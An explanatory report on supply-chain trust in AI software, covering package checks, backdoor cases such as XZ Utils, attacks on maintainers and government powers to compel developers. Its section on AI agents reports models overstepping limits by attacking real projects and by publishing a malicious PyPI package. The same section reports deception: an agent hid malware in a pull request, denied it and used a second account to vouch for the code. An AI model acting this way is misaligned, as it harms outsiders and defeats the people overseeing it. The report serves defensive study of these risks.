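# Supply-chain trust in AI software: what customers can verify about open-source code and who can tamper with it

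## What a buyer of AI software receives and what can be checked

A software supply chain is the series of steps that creates a program and delivers it to users. Developers write the code, automated systems turn it into files, and public services distribute the files. Supply-chain security addresses the risk that someone along the way adds something the customer did not ask for. AI software has the same supply chain as other software, plus a model, which nobody writes line by line.

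Suppose an insurance firm wants language models to help sort its claims. It installs LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. The gateway sits between the firm's own applications and the models, forwards each request to the right model and holds the passwords needed to reach them. For claims with medical details, the firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. For harder questions, it pays for a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. LiteLLM is a real program, and its releases in 2026 show both the use and the limits of several checks.

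### From the developer's text to the installed program

The gateway begins as source code, the human-readable text that programmers write in a language such as Python. The code is in a repository, an online store that also keeps the history of changes. Maintainers are the people authorized to accept changes or publish releases.

Much of the code the firm will run comes from other projects, though. A dependency is a package that another program needs, and it usually installs automatically with that program. Dependencies supplied 80 percent or more of the code in most applications, according to GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a survey by the largest host of open-source repositories. The median Python project named six packages directly. Counting the dependencies of dependencies, the median was 19 for Python and 683 for JavaScript, where programmers publish even one-line functions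 as separate packages. These figures are from 2020, so today's will differ, and the medians of 19 and 683 cover only projects that keep a full list of dependencies. The people the firm thinks of as the gateway's developers therefore probably wrote the smaller part of its code.

The next step is the build, the automated process that turns source code into a package, the file people install. SLSA's *Terminology*, part of a widely used set of rules for securing supply chains, counts even a ZIP archive of source code as a package, because some process made it from something else. The contents can change during any such process.

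Who runs the build varies. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, builds its packages on its own machines from source code that developers submit. On PyPI and npm, the main public services for Python and JavaScript packages, maintainers build packages on their own or rented machines and upload them. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* that the service then has no authoritative record of how the file was made. A package can also differ from the public source code.

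PyPI and npm are registries, public services that distribute packages. When the firm's administrator types the name of the gateway, the registry sends the file that currently belongs to that name. The same name may lead to a different file tomorrow, so customers can receive updates this way, but they can also receive a bad file. LiteLLM also comes as a container image, a package that holds the program and everything it needs to run. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* advises customers not to install the image under the label "latest" in live systems, because that label moves to each new build.

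Installation copies the package and its dependencies onto the firm's server. The program can then do whatever its access rights allow. Older LiteLLM images can run with full administrator rights, so a harmful line of code in any dependency could affect much more than the gateway.

### A program, a set of weights and a service

The firm gets the gateway as a package and can read the source code that the maintainers publish for it. It gets the open-weight model as weights, the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, usually without the data and process that produced them. It gets no file for the hosted model. It sends text and receives text back, and the provider can change the program or the weights without anything changing on the firm's side.

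The common term "open source" is misleading for downloadable models, because people can't read a model's weights the way they read source code. Source code sets out what a program will do. In a gateway's code, for example, a programmer can find the line that lets a user in if the password is right, understand it, and ask why there is an exception underneath. Weights are the numbers in a model's network. Developers choose the network's structure and feed it an enormous amount of text, and a training program gradually adjusts the weights until the network's output fits that text. Nobody decides what a particular weight should be, and a single weight does not stand for a rule. Someone who opens the file finds billions of values and no statement of what the model will do.

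Specialists can work backwards from a compiled program's machine instructions to learn what it does, although the instructions are hard to read. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, claims that this can yield a total description of what an ordinary program does, and that nobody has anything close for models. "Total" is an overstatement, since the work is slow and partial for any large program, but the contrast with models holds. In July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is limited reassurance, because there are no reliable ways to find hidden behaviour in a model's weights.

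People disagree about what counts as a model's source code. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that it is the training data, because developers use data to program a neural network. He therefore rejects the official definition of open-source AI, which permits secret training data. The Open Source Initiative, the body behind that definition, says in *State of the Source at ATO 2025* that it aims to secure the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system, and it too complains that people confuse open weights with open source. The practical difference matters more to the insurance firm than the label. The firm can run an open-weight model and train it further, but as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explains in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, outsiders cannot investigate such a model nearly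 as thoroughly as open-source software. Even the complete training data would not show what the model will do with a given claim.

Models can also depend on earlier models, much as programs depend on other programs, because developers often start from somebody else's weights and train them a little further. The Open Source Initiative reports that Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most common starting point, with about 2.5 percent of all models on the sharing site Hugging Face building on it. A firm that downloads a model from a small European developer may be running mostly Alibaba's work. To run any model, the firm also needs an ordinary program that loads the weights, and that program has its own source code and dependencies.

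### Mistakes and backdoors

A vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker can exploit. Most vulnerabilities are accidental. For example, a programmer may forget to limit the length of an input, and an overlong one overwrites part of the computer's memory. A backdoor is a deliberately hidden function that gives access or control to anyone who knows its trigger, the input that activates it. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on automated backdoor detection, uses "code-level backdoor" for hidden features in a program's own code, as distinct from backdoors that poisoned training data creates in a model. The firm's gateway could contain a code-level backdoor, and its open-weight model could contain one created by poisoned training data.

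In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon divide a backdoor into four parts. One of their examples is a D-Link router that let in anyone whose browser identified itself with a certain odd string. The *input source* was the network connection. The *trigger* was a comparison with that string, which nobody would write by accident. The *payload*, meaning the steps that follow the trigger, was a jump past the password check. This led to a *privileged state*, here the rights of a legitimate user.

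Intent is often much harder to establish. Thomas and Francillon compare what the developer planned, what the program does and what the user expects. A backdoor is something the developer planned and the program contains but the user does not expect, while an accidental vulnerability is in the program without anyone having planned it. They call a flaw a deniable backdoor if it looks like a bug and there are non-technical reasons to suspect intent, but no proof that the developer planned it. Someone examining only the code cannot tell such a flaw from an accident.

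Malicious code can differ from harmless code by a single character. In November 2003, somebody tried to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, by adding two lines that looked like a routine error check. In the programming language C, `== 0` tests whether a value is zero, while `= 0` sets it to zero. The new lines had one equals sign where a reader would expect two, so they would have set the user's identity number to zero instead of testing it. Zero is the number of the administrator, who may do anything, so any program that made a certain invalid request would have gained full control of the machine.

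Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) recounts how a two-line change to the Linux code was exposed when the developer Larry McVoy noticed that it lacked the usual pointer to a record of its approval. Someone, still unidentified ten years later, had apparently broken into a server holding a second copy of the code. If a trusted programmer had submitted the same two lines through the normal process, they could plausibly have blamed a typing error made while tired.

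This ambiguity affects the statistics too. GitHub examined a random sample of 521 public vulnerability notices and found that 17 percent concerned openly malicious behaviour, mostly in little-used npm packages. Only 0.2 percent of the alerts it sent to developers concerned such cases, so mistakes are clearly the more common problem. But a backdoor that passed for a mistake would be counted in the other 83 percent, and its fix would look like any other fix. None of the eleven real backdoors that Thomas and Francillon tabulate is deniable, which may only mean that deniable ones are rarely listed as backdoors. The firm should fix the flaw whether or not it was deliberate, but it may not be able to tell from the code whether to go on trusting the developer.

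### Hashes and signatures

Some checks need no understanding of a file's contents, and they work for weights as well as for programs. A hash is a short string that a fixed mathematical procedure calculates from a file. The common procedure SHA-256 gives 64 characters whatever the size of the input. Ciphers Online's *SHA-256 Hash Generator* has a small example:

| Input | Start of the SHA-256 hash |
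|---|---|
| hello world | b94d27b9… |
| Hello world | 64ec88ca… |

The capital letter changes a single bit of the input, but the two hashes have nothing recognisable in common. The glossary entry *message digest* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same property. If the firm's copy of the gateway has the hash that the developer published, then for all practical purposes it is the same file, bit for bit. The firm can also write that hash into its installation instructions, which is called pinning. Its servers will then accept only this file, even if the registry later attaches the file's name to a different one.

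A file can have a matching hash and still be harmful. In March 2026 somebody put harmful versions of LiteLLM on PyPI without going through the project's normal release process. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* notes that the hashes were valid because they correctly matched the harmful files.

A digital signature adds evidence of origin. The signer has a private key, which is a long secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may have. When a maintainer finishes a new release of the gateway, the maintainer's computer calculates the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, which is sent with the file. The firm's computer calculates the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. The test fails if anyone altered the file after signing or signed it with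 a different key. Signing does not keep the contents secret, according to NIST's *digital signature* entry.

Customers can check the signature on a LiteLLM image with one command in a free tool called cosign, and LiteLLM's guide gives the command. The check confirms that someone used the signing key, but not who used it. LiteLLM replaced its key on 23 October 2026, two days after an incident, and now tells customers to trust the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0, which came out on 21 October. A later image signed with the old key could still pass the check, even if a thief had signed it.

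LiteLLM has kept no permanent signing key since 15 November 2026. For each release, LiteLLM obtains a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, a public signing service. The certificate names the project's automated release process, and a public log records the signature. The firm now has to trust Sigstore as well, though outsiders can monitor the public log for certificates that Sigstore should not have issued. The package registry PyPI uses the same method for its own signed statements. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that these statements show where a package came from but not whether it deserves trust.

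Signatures can cover claims about a file as well as the file itself. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. A reproducible build gives an identical package every time from the same source, tools and instructions, so an outsider can repeat the build and compare hashes instead of trusting the developer.

### The links and the checks

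SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives a known attack for each link in the chain. At the software company SolarWinds, for instance, attackers got into the build system and planted a tool that added malicious code during each build, so reading the source code would not have revealed it. The table below adapts the SLSA list to the insurance firm and adds the firm's two models.

| Link | Question to ask | Check that addresses it |
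|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who controls the project, and in which jurisdiction, meaning which country's authorities can compel them? | Research into owners, maintainers and law |
| Source code | Does the text contain a flaw or a backdoor? | Reading by skilled people; search programs and AI models |
| Repository | Did a second person approve each change? | Change history and approval records |
| Dependencies | What else comes with the program? | A full list of packages, with the same checks on each |
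| Build | Does the package come from the published source and nothing else? | Provenance attestation; reproducible build |
| Registry and download | Is this the file that the developer released? | Hash and signature |
| Package name | Is this the right project or a look-alike? | Comparison with the project's own site and repository |
| Installation and use | What can the program reach once it runs? | Limited access rights; no default passwords |
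| Open-weight model | Is the file authentic, and does the model misbehave on some inputs? | Hash and signature for the file; tests of behaviour |
| Hosted model | What is really answering the requests? | Tests from outside; audits and evidence from the provider |

The checks are weakest against a dishonest developer. SLSA's example is SpySheriff, malicious software that its makers sold as protection against spyware. A signature from its makers would still have been genuine. For open-source software, provenance at least pushes such a developer to put the harmful code in the public source, where somebody may find it. SLSA offers no solution to a malicious producer of closed software. The firm's hosted model is closed software, and the firm never receives a copy.

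## Who is in a position to tamper with the code

Anyone who wants to alter the insurance firm's gateway has to change a file somewhere between the programmer's keyboard and the firm's server. An employee or maintainer can do this. So can a newcomer who has earned the maintainers' trust, a thief with a maintainer's password or key, whoever controls a dependency or the build service, the operator of the registry, and an AI agent that submits changes. They differ in how much they can change without anyone else's approval and how much evidence they leave for a customer to find.

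### Employees and maintainers

Maintainers already have access to the code, and in small projects they can often change it or publish a release without anyone else's agreement. A company's programmers have similar access to its code. Hashes and signatures don't protect against these insiders, but the repository records what changed, when, and under which account, so their changes can be traced, at least in principle.

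A second reviewer might catch a dishonest insider. In many public projects, a customer can see whether the maintainers require another person to approve each change, and can check the record to see whether they follow this rule. The record shows little about how carefully the reviewer read the change. An insider can also put harmful code only in the package, where comparing the package with the public source could reveal it. Someone with enough permissions can rewrite a repository's history, so older copies on other people's machines may be the only evidence of what it used to contain.

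Some insiders may act under government orders, since some countries can compel developers to comply. Others work under false identities. SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK's Sapphire Sleet* links Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state-sponsored hacking group, to the country's remote IT-worker schemes, which raise money for the regime. A programmer hired through such a scheme has an employee's access for as long as the job lasts. The insurance firm can't vet its suppliers' staff, but it can ask how the suppliers vet them.

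### A newcomer who earns trust: XZ Utils

Almost anyone can propose a change to an open-source project. On GitHub, the proposal is a pull request, a set of edits that enters the project only when a maintainer merges it. A newcomer therefore starts with hardly any access, but can gain a maintainer's rights through months or years of good work. An attacker who takes this route leaves a long public record of useful contributions, much like that of an honest volunteer.

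The best-known case is XZ Utils, a set of compression programs that most versions of Linux include. Its lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, was a tired volunteer. In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began trying to gain a position in the project, an effort that lasted more than two years. Other accounts, with names such as Jigar Kumar, pressured Collin. Investigators suspect that these accounts belonged to the same campaign, and none has any visible presence in software development outside those years. Collin eventually gave Jia Tan a maintainer's rights.

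Jia Tan added the backdoor in version 5.6.0, in February 2024, and it remained in 5.6.1. It let anyone holding a particular private key take control of an affected machine through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Several Linux distributors had modified OpenSSH in a way that made it load XZ's code. Someone who controlled a small compression project could therefore get into one of the most sensitive programs on a server.

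Two compressed files in the public repository held the backdoor's harmful code, but they did nothing by themselves. An altered build script started the steps that unpacked the files and inserted the code into the program. Jia Tan put that script only in the release files, the archives that distributors download to make their packages. Someone who read the entire public repository would have seen the compressed files but no sign of how they could run.

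Comparing the release with the repository file by file would have revealed the script. It would probably have revealed harmless differences too, because release archives often contain automatically generated files, so someone would still have had to read and understand the script. Building the program and examining the result would not reliably have exposed the inserted code either, because the script appears to have inserted it only when building a package for certain common kinds of Linux system.

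In March 2024 Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, was investigating slow performance in a development version of Debian. He noticed that OpenSSH logins used too much processor time and caused errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced the problem to a backdoor in XZ, which he might never have found if the code had run a little faster. The news became public on 29 March. By then the compromised versions had reached the development versions of several major Linux distributions, but few systems in live use.

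Distributors went back to older versions of XZ. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, delayed a test release by a week and rebuilt all its packages because it could not rule out that the backdoor had affected other packages. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found that at least 35 container images on Docker Hub, a public registry, still contained the backdoor. Some were old Debian development images, which Debian chose to keep for historical purposes.

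Jia Tan's identity and sponsor remain unproven. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought the campaign fitted the pattern of APT29, a group that analysts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The journalist Thomas Claburn thought any state or well-resourced private group could have been behind it. The campaign's patience is consistent with both views.

In April 2024 two open-source foundations warned that strangers had also tried to talk their way into JavaScript projects. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes attackers who publish a useful package and look after it like real maintainers for weeks or months before they misuse it. A new maintainer gives the insurance firm a reason to compare the next few releases with the source more carefully, though most new maintainers are honest.

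### Stolen accounts and the North Korean campaigns

A thief who steals a maintainer's password or key gets all the maintainer's access, without the years of work it takes to earn it, until somebody notices. The sign of such a theft is a release that the maintainer does not remember making, often with no matching change in the public source. Comparing the package with the source can reveal such a release, and so can a provenance attestation that is missing or names an unfamiliar build process.

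Attackers can also trick a maintainer into giving them access. According to AWS, a North Korea-linked group took over three popular JavaScript packages this way (debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios in March 2026). Each time, the group published an update containing malicious code, which reached organizations that automatically took the latest version. Axios normally gets more than 100 million downloads a week. AWS, citing the security company Wiz, reports that the debug and chalk attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

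AWS has medium confidence that Sapphire Sleet carried out the three attacks and a small one in March 2025 on a package named typo-crypto, which AWS regards as a rehearsal. Its analysts found similar methods, reused code and distinctive details of the servers the attackers used to send instructions. Others had already attributed the axios attack to this group, but the link to the other three was new. Other attackers can copy code and methods, so this kind of evidence supports an attribution but doesn't prove it.

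A second campaign, PolinRider, spreads mainly through developers' own computers. It had poisoned over 7,600 GitHub repositories by November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware*. One method is a fake job offer with a programming test that contains malware. The attackers then use the victim's access to plant harmful code in every repository they can reach. The security company SafeDep found one new piece of the malware in 375 public repositories belonging to 260 accounts, with no evidence that this piece had spread through PyPI or npm. A firm that installed only from those two registries would therefore probably have avoided it, although the campaign has also published harmful packages through hijacked maintainer accounts.

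Security researchers link PolinRider to North Korea through Contagious Interview, a long-running campaign of fake recruitment. They assess that PolinRider is a branch of this campaign and uses the access that Contagious Interview gains to developers' computers to alter code. Like the Amazon findings, this assessment does not prove who gave the orders.

It is hard to tell whether the campaigns are growing, because the published counts measure different things. SiliconANGLE's *Lazarus turns open source into a weapon in its latest global espionage* (2025) reports that the security company Sonatype blocked 234 packages from January to July 2025 that it tied to Lazarus, another name used for the North Korean hackers. Sonatype counted packages, while the PolinRider total counts repositories and Amazon describes four attacks. One of those four may have reached more companies than all 234 packages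 together.

### Dependencies, build services and registries

Many of the organizations that received the bad axios release had probably never chosen axios, which came as a dependency of other software. Whoever controls a dependency can run code on the firm's server with the gateway's access rights, without touching the gateway's repository. The trace of the tampering is in a project the firm may never have heard of, so the firm has to check every package on its full list of dependencies, which is a lot of work when a program brings in hundreds.

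AWS has seen attackers split harmful behaviour among several packages, each of which looks harmless to a scanner that examines them one at a time. It has also seen packages that fetch part of their instructions from a server the attacker controls. The attacker can then make every installed copy harmful at once by changing what the server sends. Pinning does not help because the package's hash stays the same, so the firm would have to detect the attack from the program's network activity.

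Whoever controls the build service can alter the package after people have reviewed the source, as in the SolarWinds attack. The package then differs from what the source should produce, and an independent rebuild can reveal the difference if the build is reproducible. A provenance attestation may not reveal it, because a build service under an attacker's control can still issue a genuine statement that it built the file.

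Outsiders can get into build services. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes an automated account that attacked the build systems of six major open-source projects in February 2026. Over about 37 hours, it submitted 14 pull requests and ran its own code in three of the projects, including Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan their software for security problems. Build services often start work on a proposed change before a maintainer has approved it, so a stranger may reach them just by submitting a pull request.

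The registry's operator, or anyone who breaks into the registry, could replace a file or send one customer a different file from everybody else. Pinning the file's hash would expose the change, but a customer installing for the first time has no earlier hash to compare, so needs the developer's signature or a hash from somewhere other than the registry. These checks are among the easier ones to automate, but they don't help against a harmful package that somebody has uploaded to the registry, as happened with LiteLLM and axios.

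### AI agents that submit changes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can browse the web, write files and use online accounts over many steps. An agent that submits changes has only the rights of the account it uses, which is usually one the maintainers do not know, and its proposals leave the same public record as a person's. However, it can work much faster than a person. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent that opened an account on 1 February 2026 and made 103 pull requests to 95 repositories within two weeks. Maintainers merged several, and the agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid work, citing the merged changes as references. A history of merged changes does not give an account a maintainer's rights, but it tends to make maintainers less suspicious.

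Agents can also pressure maintainers, as the accounts around Jia Tan did. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, rejected an agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind, according to Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models.

The most detailed case comes from a safety test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, measured how well models solved hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other two. Most of the 19 belonged to one long chain of activity by a single agent, so The Hacker News' *Claude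 Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against treating 17 and 2 as rates for comparing the models.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. It had also switched off the developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure everything the models could do. The models are not publicly available in this form. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also crossed the limits in some runs with correct instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considered the attacks entirely unsurprising under those conditions.

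In the most serious run, an agent running Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything related to its exercise and found myNetwork, a real network-scanning program with no connection to the test. The agent mistakenly assumed that a harmful update to this program would reach a computer in the exercise, so it opened a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware. The Hacker News reports that if the maintainer had merged it, the malware would have reached the project's other developers and later anyone who downloaded its installers.

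Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his job prospects, read the change and publicly warned that the pull request contained malware (Reuters, 2026). The agent denied it, then used a second account, posing as a German engineer, to say that the code was clean and press for its approval. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly.

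SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he tested the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for help, and that both supported his first reading. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons. But testing has its own risks. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, the agent briefly had access to the environment where a suspicious outsider ran its code.

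The attempt lasted about 34 hours. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour they had stopped all the runs. AISI has found no real-world harm from it, but acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance. The deception could achieve less because the second account had no power to approve anything. In a project that lets two little-known accounts approve each other's work, one agent could run both. Customers who check approval records should therefore also check who the approvers are and how long they have been around.

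It is unclear how far the agent's output reflected any recognition that the maintainer was real. Anthropic concluded in October that the model had shown severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). AISI researchers then reran the situation in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes that pointed to a real person on the real internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). With all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

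The researchers also gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour was limited to one project or model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent. The newer Anthropic models did so in 1 percent or less. The lower rates may be a real improvement, but those models also suspected much more often that they were being tested. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain because its reasoning usually stated that the results it was seeing were fake. These percentages don't measure how often agents attack projects in ordinary use.

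The agent's code had to pass a maintainer to reach the users of myNetwork, but in a separate incident in Anthropic's own tests, no one stood in the way. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, during an exercise that a configuration error had connected to the internet, had opened a PyPI account and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI does not require a second person to approve a new package, so the first person able to stop a malicious one may be the customer about to install it.

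## How governments can make developers alter software

A government can make four demands of software developers. It can demand data, such as the messages a customer stores with a company. It can require developers to report security flaws to officials before the public hears of them. It can order them to weaken or change the product. And it can order them not to reveal that they received a demand.

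Public arguments about foreign software often treat these as the same thing, but they affect the insurance firm in different ways. A demand for data matters for the hosted model, because its provider receives the text of the claims. It matters much less for the gateway, whose developers normally don't see what passes through a copy on the firm's own server. An early report of a flaw doesn't change the program, but it can give an intelligence service time to exploit the flaw. Only an order to change the product alters the files that the firm installs.

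### What the laws allow

| Law | Data | Early reports of flaws | Changes to a product | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law | Yes, under a general duty to help | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; the general duty might cover them | Yes |
| China: 2021 vulnerability rules | No | Yes, within two days | Repairs only | Limits on publishing flaws |
| Australia: Assistance and Access Act | Help with access; content still needs a warrant | No | Yes, but no "systemic weakness" | Yes |
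| UK: technical capability notice | Through separate warrants | No | Yes | Yes |
| US: national security letter | Subscriber and billing records | No | No | Usually |
| US: section 702 directive | Messages of foreigners abroad | No | Unclear; duty to give "assistance" | Yes |
| Russia: FSB law and 2016 amendments | Yes | No | Yes, for communications providers | Yes, about methods |

Critics of Chinese software most often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to help with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require that help, a power also described in China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*. Neither article lists the kinds of help officials may ask for. The wording easily covers an order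 to hand over customer data. It might also cover an order to plant a backdoor, but the law never mentions software, and no publicly known case has settled the question.

The law requires the agencies to respect human rights and stay within their powers, and it allows people to complain about abuses, but it doesn't require an independent judge to approve a request beforehand. If someone obstructs intelligence work, the agency can ask their employer to discipline them, and the authorities can detain them for up to 15 days or prosecute them.

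China rejects the critics' reading. Yang Jiechi, then one of its most senior diplomats, told the Munich Security Conference in 2019 that Chinese law does not require companies to install backdoors. The telecoms company Huawei obtained a legal opinion that agreed, and its founder said he would refuse such a request. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that the law's wording hardly matters if no court would protect a company that refused.

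China's 2021 vulnerability rules are much more specific. Suppliers must report flaws promptly and see that customers get a repair (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). They have two days to report a flaw to the industry ministry, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The law firm Garrigues says that a supplier that fails to repair or report a flaw can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, and that platforms that publish flaws must generally wait until a fix exists.

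Developers everywhere commonly wait for a fix before publicizing a flaw, but China's rules are unusual because the state learns of the flaw while customers are still exposed. In the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry reach China's civilian intelligence service. The rules' official purpose is faster repair, and they do require repairs.

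The ministry has already applied this policy to a flaw in open-source software. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free package that many Java programs use to keep records of what they do, and reported it privately to the American foundation that maintains the package. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Nobody had tampered with Log4j, so a customer reading its code would have found only the accidental flaw. The useful defence was to update quickly.

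Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 explicitly covers changes to products. Agencies can ask a company for voluntary help, or issue a technical assistance notice, which requires it to help using a capability it already has. The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval, can issue a technical capability notice, which requires the company to build a new capability. The Act applies to anyone who develops software for an online service with users in Australia, so a foreign open-source developer could in principle receive a notice.

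No notice may require a systemic weakness, which the Act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. A notice might therefore lawfully require an altered update for one suspect's phone, but not for every phone. The Act also forbids a targeted change if it creates a material risk that outsiders could reach other people's secure information. Technology companies objected that this distinction is hard to maintain, since a tool that works on one phone usually works on others.

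The limit would rule out a backdoor in the gateway package that everybody downloads, but might not rule out one in a special copy for a single customer. The insurance firm could detect such a copy by comparing its file's hash with other customers' hashes.

A company that receives a capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired senior judge. Anyone who reveals a notice without permission risks five years in prison. Programmers feared that agencies would secretly order an employee to sabotage the employer's product. The Department of Home Affairs replied that notices go to companies, not to their staff, but this offers little reassurance to a maintainer who works alone. The first official figures, to June 2019, showed seven voluntary requests from police and no compulsory notices, but excluded the domestic intelligence service.

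### Apple and the British notice

The UK home secretary can issue a technical capability notice under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, but a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. The notice can require a company to be able to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The company may ask for a review but may not reveal the notice without permission. The power applies to telecommunications operators, a term that includes many online services. A volunteer who publishes a code library and runs no service would probably not be covered.

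Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that keeps the keys to a customer's online storage only on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even when it receives a lawful request. In February 2025, after receiving a notice from the British government, Apple withdrew the setting in the UK, and customers there could see that they had lost the protection. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have withdrawn the setting to comply with the notice, although the details of the notice are not public.

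In early 2025, Apple challenged the British government's demand before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret, but the tribunal refused in April. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), record that Apple's first claim ended because of a change of circumstances and that Apple brought a second in July 2026.

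On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The judges thought "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew this, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty are bringing a parallel challenge, which Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes as a case against disproportionate surveillance powers. Customers outside the UK could still turn the setting on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

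The government replies that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability to help the police that it has had for years. A spokesperson told Martin that strict safeguards apply and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems or data. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. Even though the case involved one of the world's richest companies, almost two years passed between the first press reports and official confirmation, so a small developer's silence is poor evidence that no order exists.

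### American and Russian orders

A national security letter is a demand that the FBI, the US federal police agency, can issue without a judge's approval. The FBI can use it to obtain a customer's name, address and billing records from a communications company, but not to obtain the content of messages or to change a program. The FBI can usually forbid the company to mention the letter, and the company can ask a court to review both the demand and the ban.

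Directives under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act are broader, and have required communications companies to give all the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed to collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A company can contest a directive before a special court that mostly meets in secret. Yahoo contested a demand under an earlier version of the law and lost in 2008. Little of the court's work is public, so it is unclear how much a company could be required to alter a product as "assistance".

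One American attempt to make a company write new code took place in public. In February 2016, after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to make a version of the iPhone's software that would let investigators guess a dead attacker's passcode without the phone erasing its data. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew its request when an outside party unlocked the phone. A judge in New York had meanwhile rejected a similar request in another case, so it remained unsettled whether courts could force a company to write such code.

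Russia's law on the FSB, its domestic security service, requires organizations to assist the service and communications providers to add equipment and software to their systems when the FSB asks. Of these laws, it covers product changes most explicitly. Amendments from 2016 require messaging services to store users' messages and give the FSB what it needs to decode them. Russian law requires court authorization before interception, but the European Court of Human Rights found in 2015 that the security services did not have to show the authorization to the provider, so the provider couldn't check it.

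The FSB demanded decryption keys from the messaging company Telegram, saying it needed them to investigate terrorism. Telegram refused and said it could not provide keys for its most strongly encrypted chats. Russia blocked the service from 2018 to 2020. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the decryption requirement in 2024, after Russia had left its jurisdiction. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that the US Commerce Department relied on the duty to cooperate that Russia imposes on companies when it banned the antivirus company Kaspersky. The department based its decision on what Russia could demand of Kaspersky and did not need proof that the company had tampered with its software.

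### Pressure without a legal order

Officials may not need any of these laws. They can threaten a developer's job, visit their family or cancel a contract, leaving no document for a court to review.

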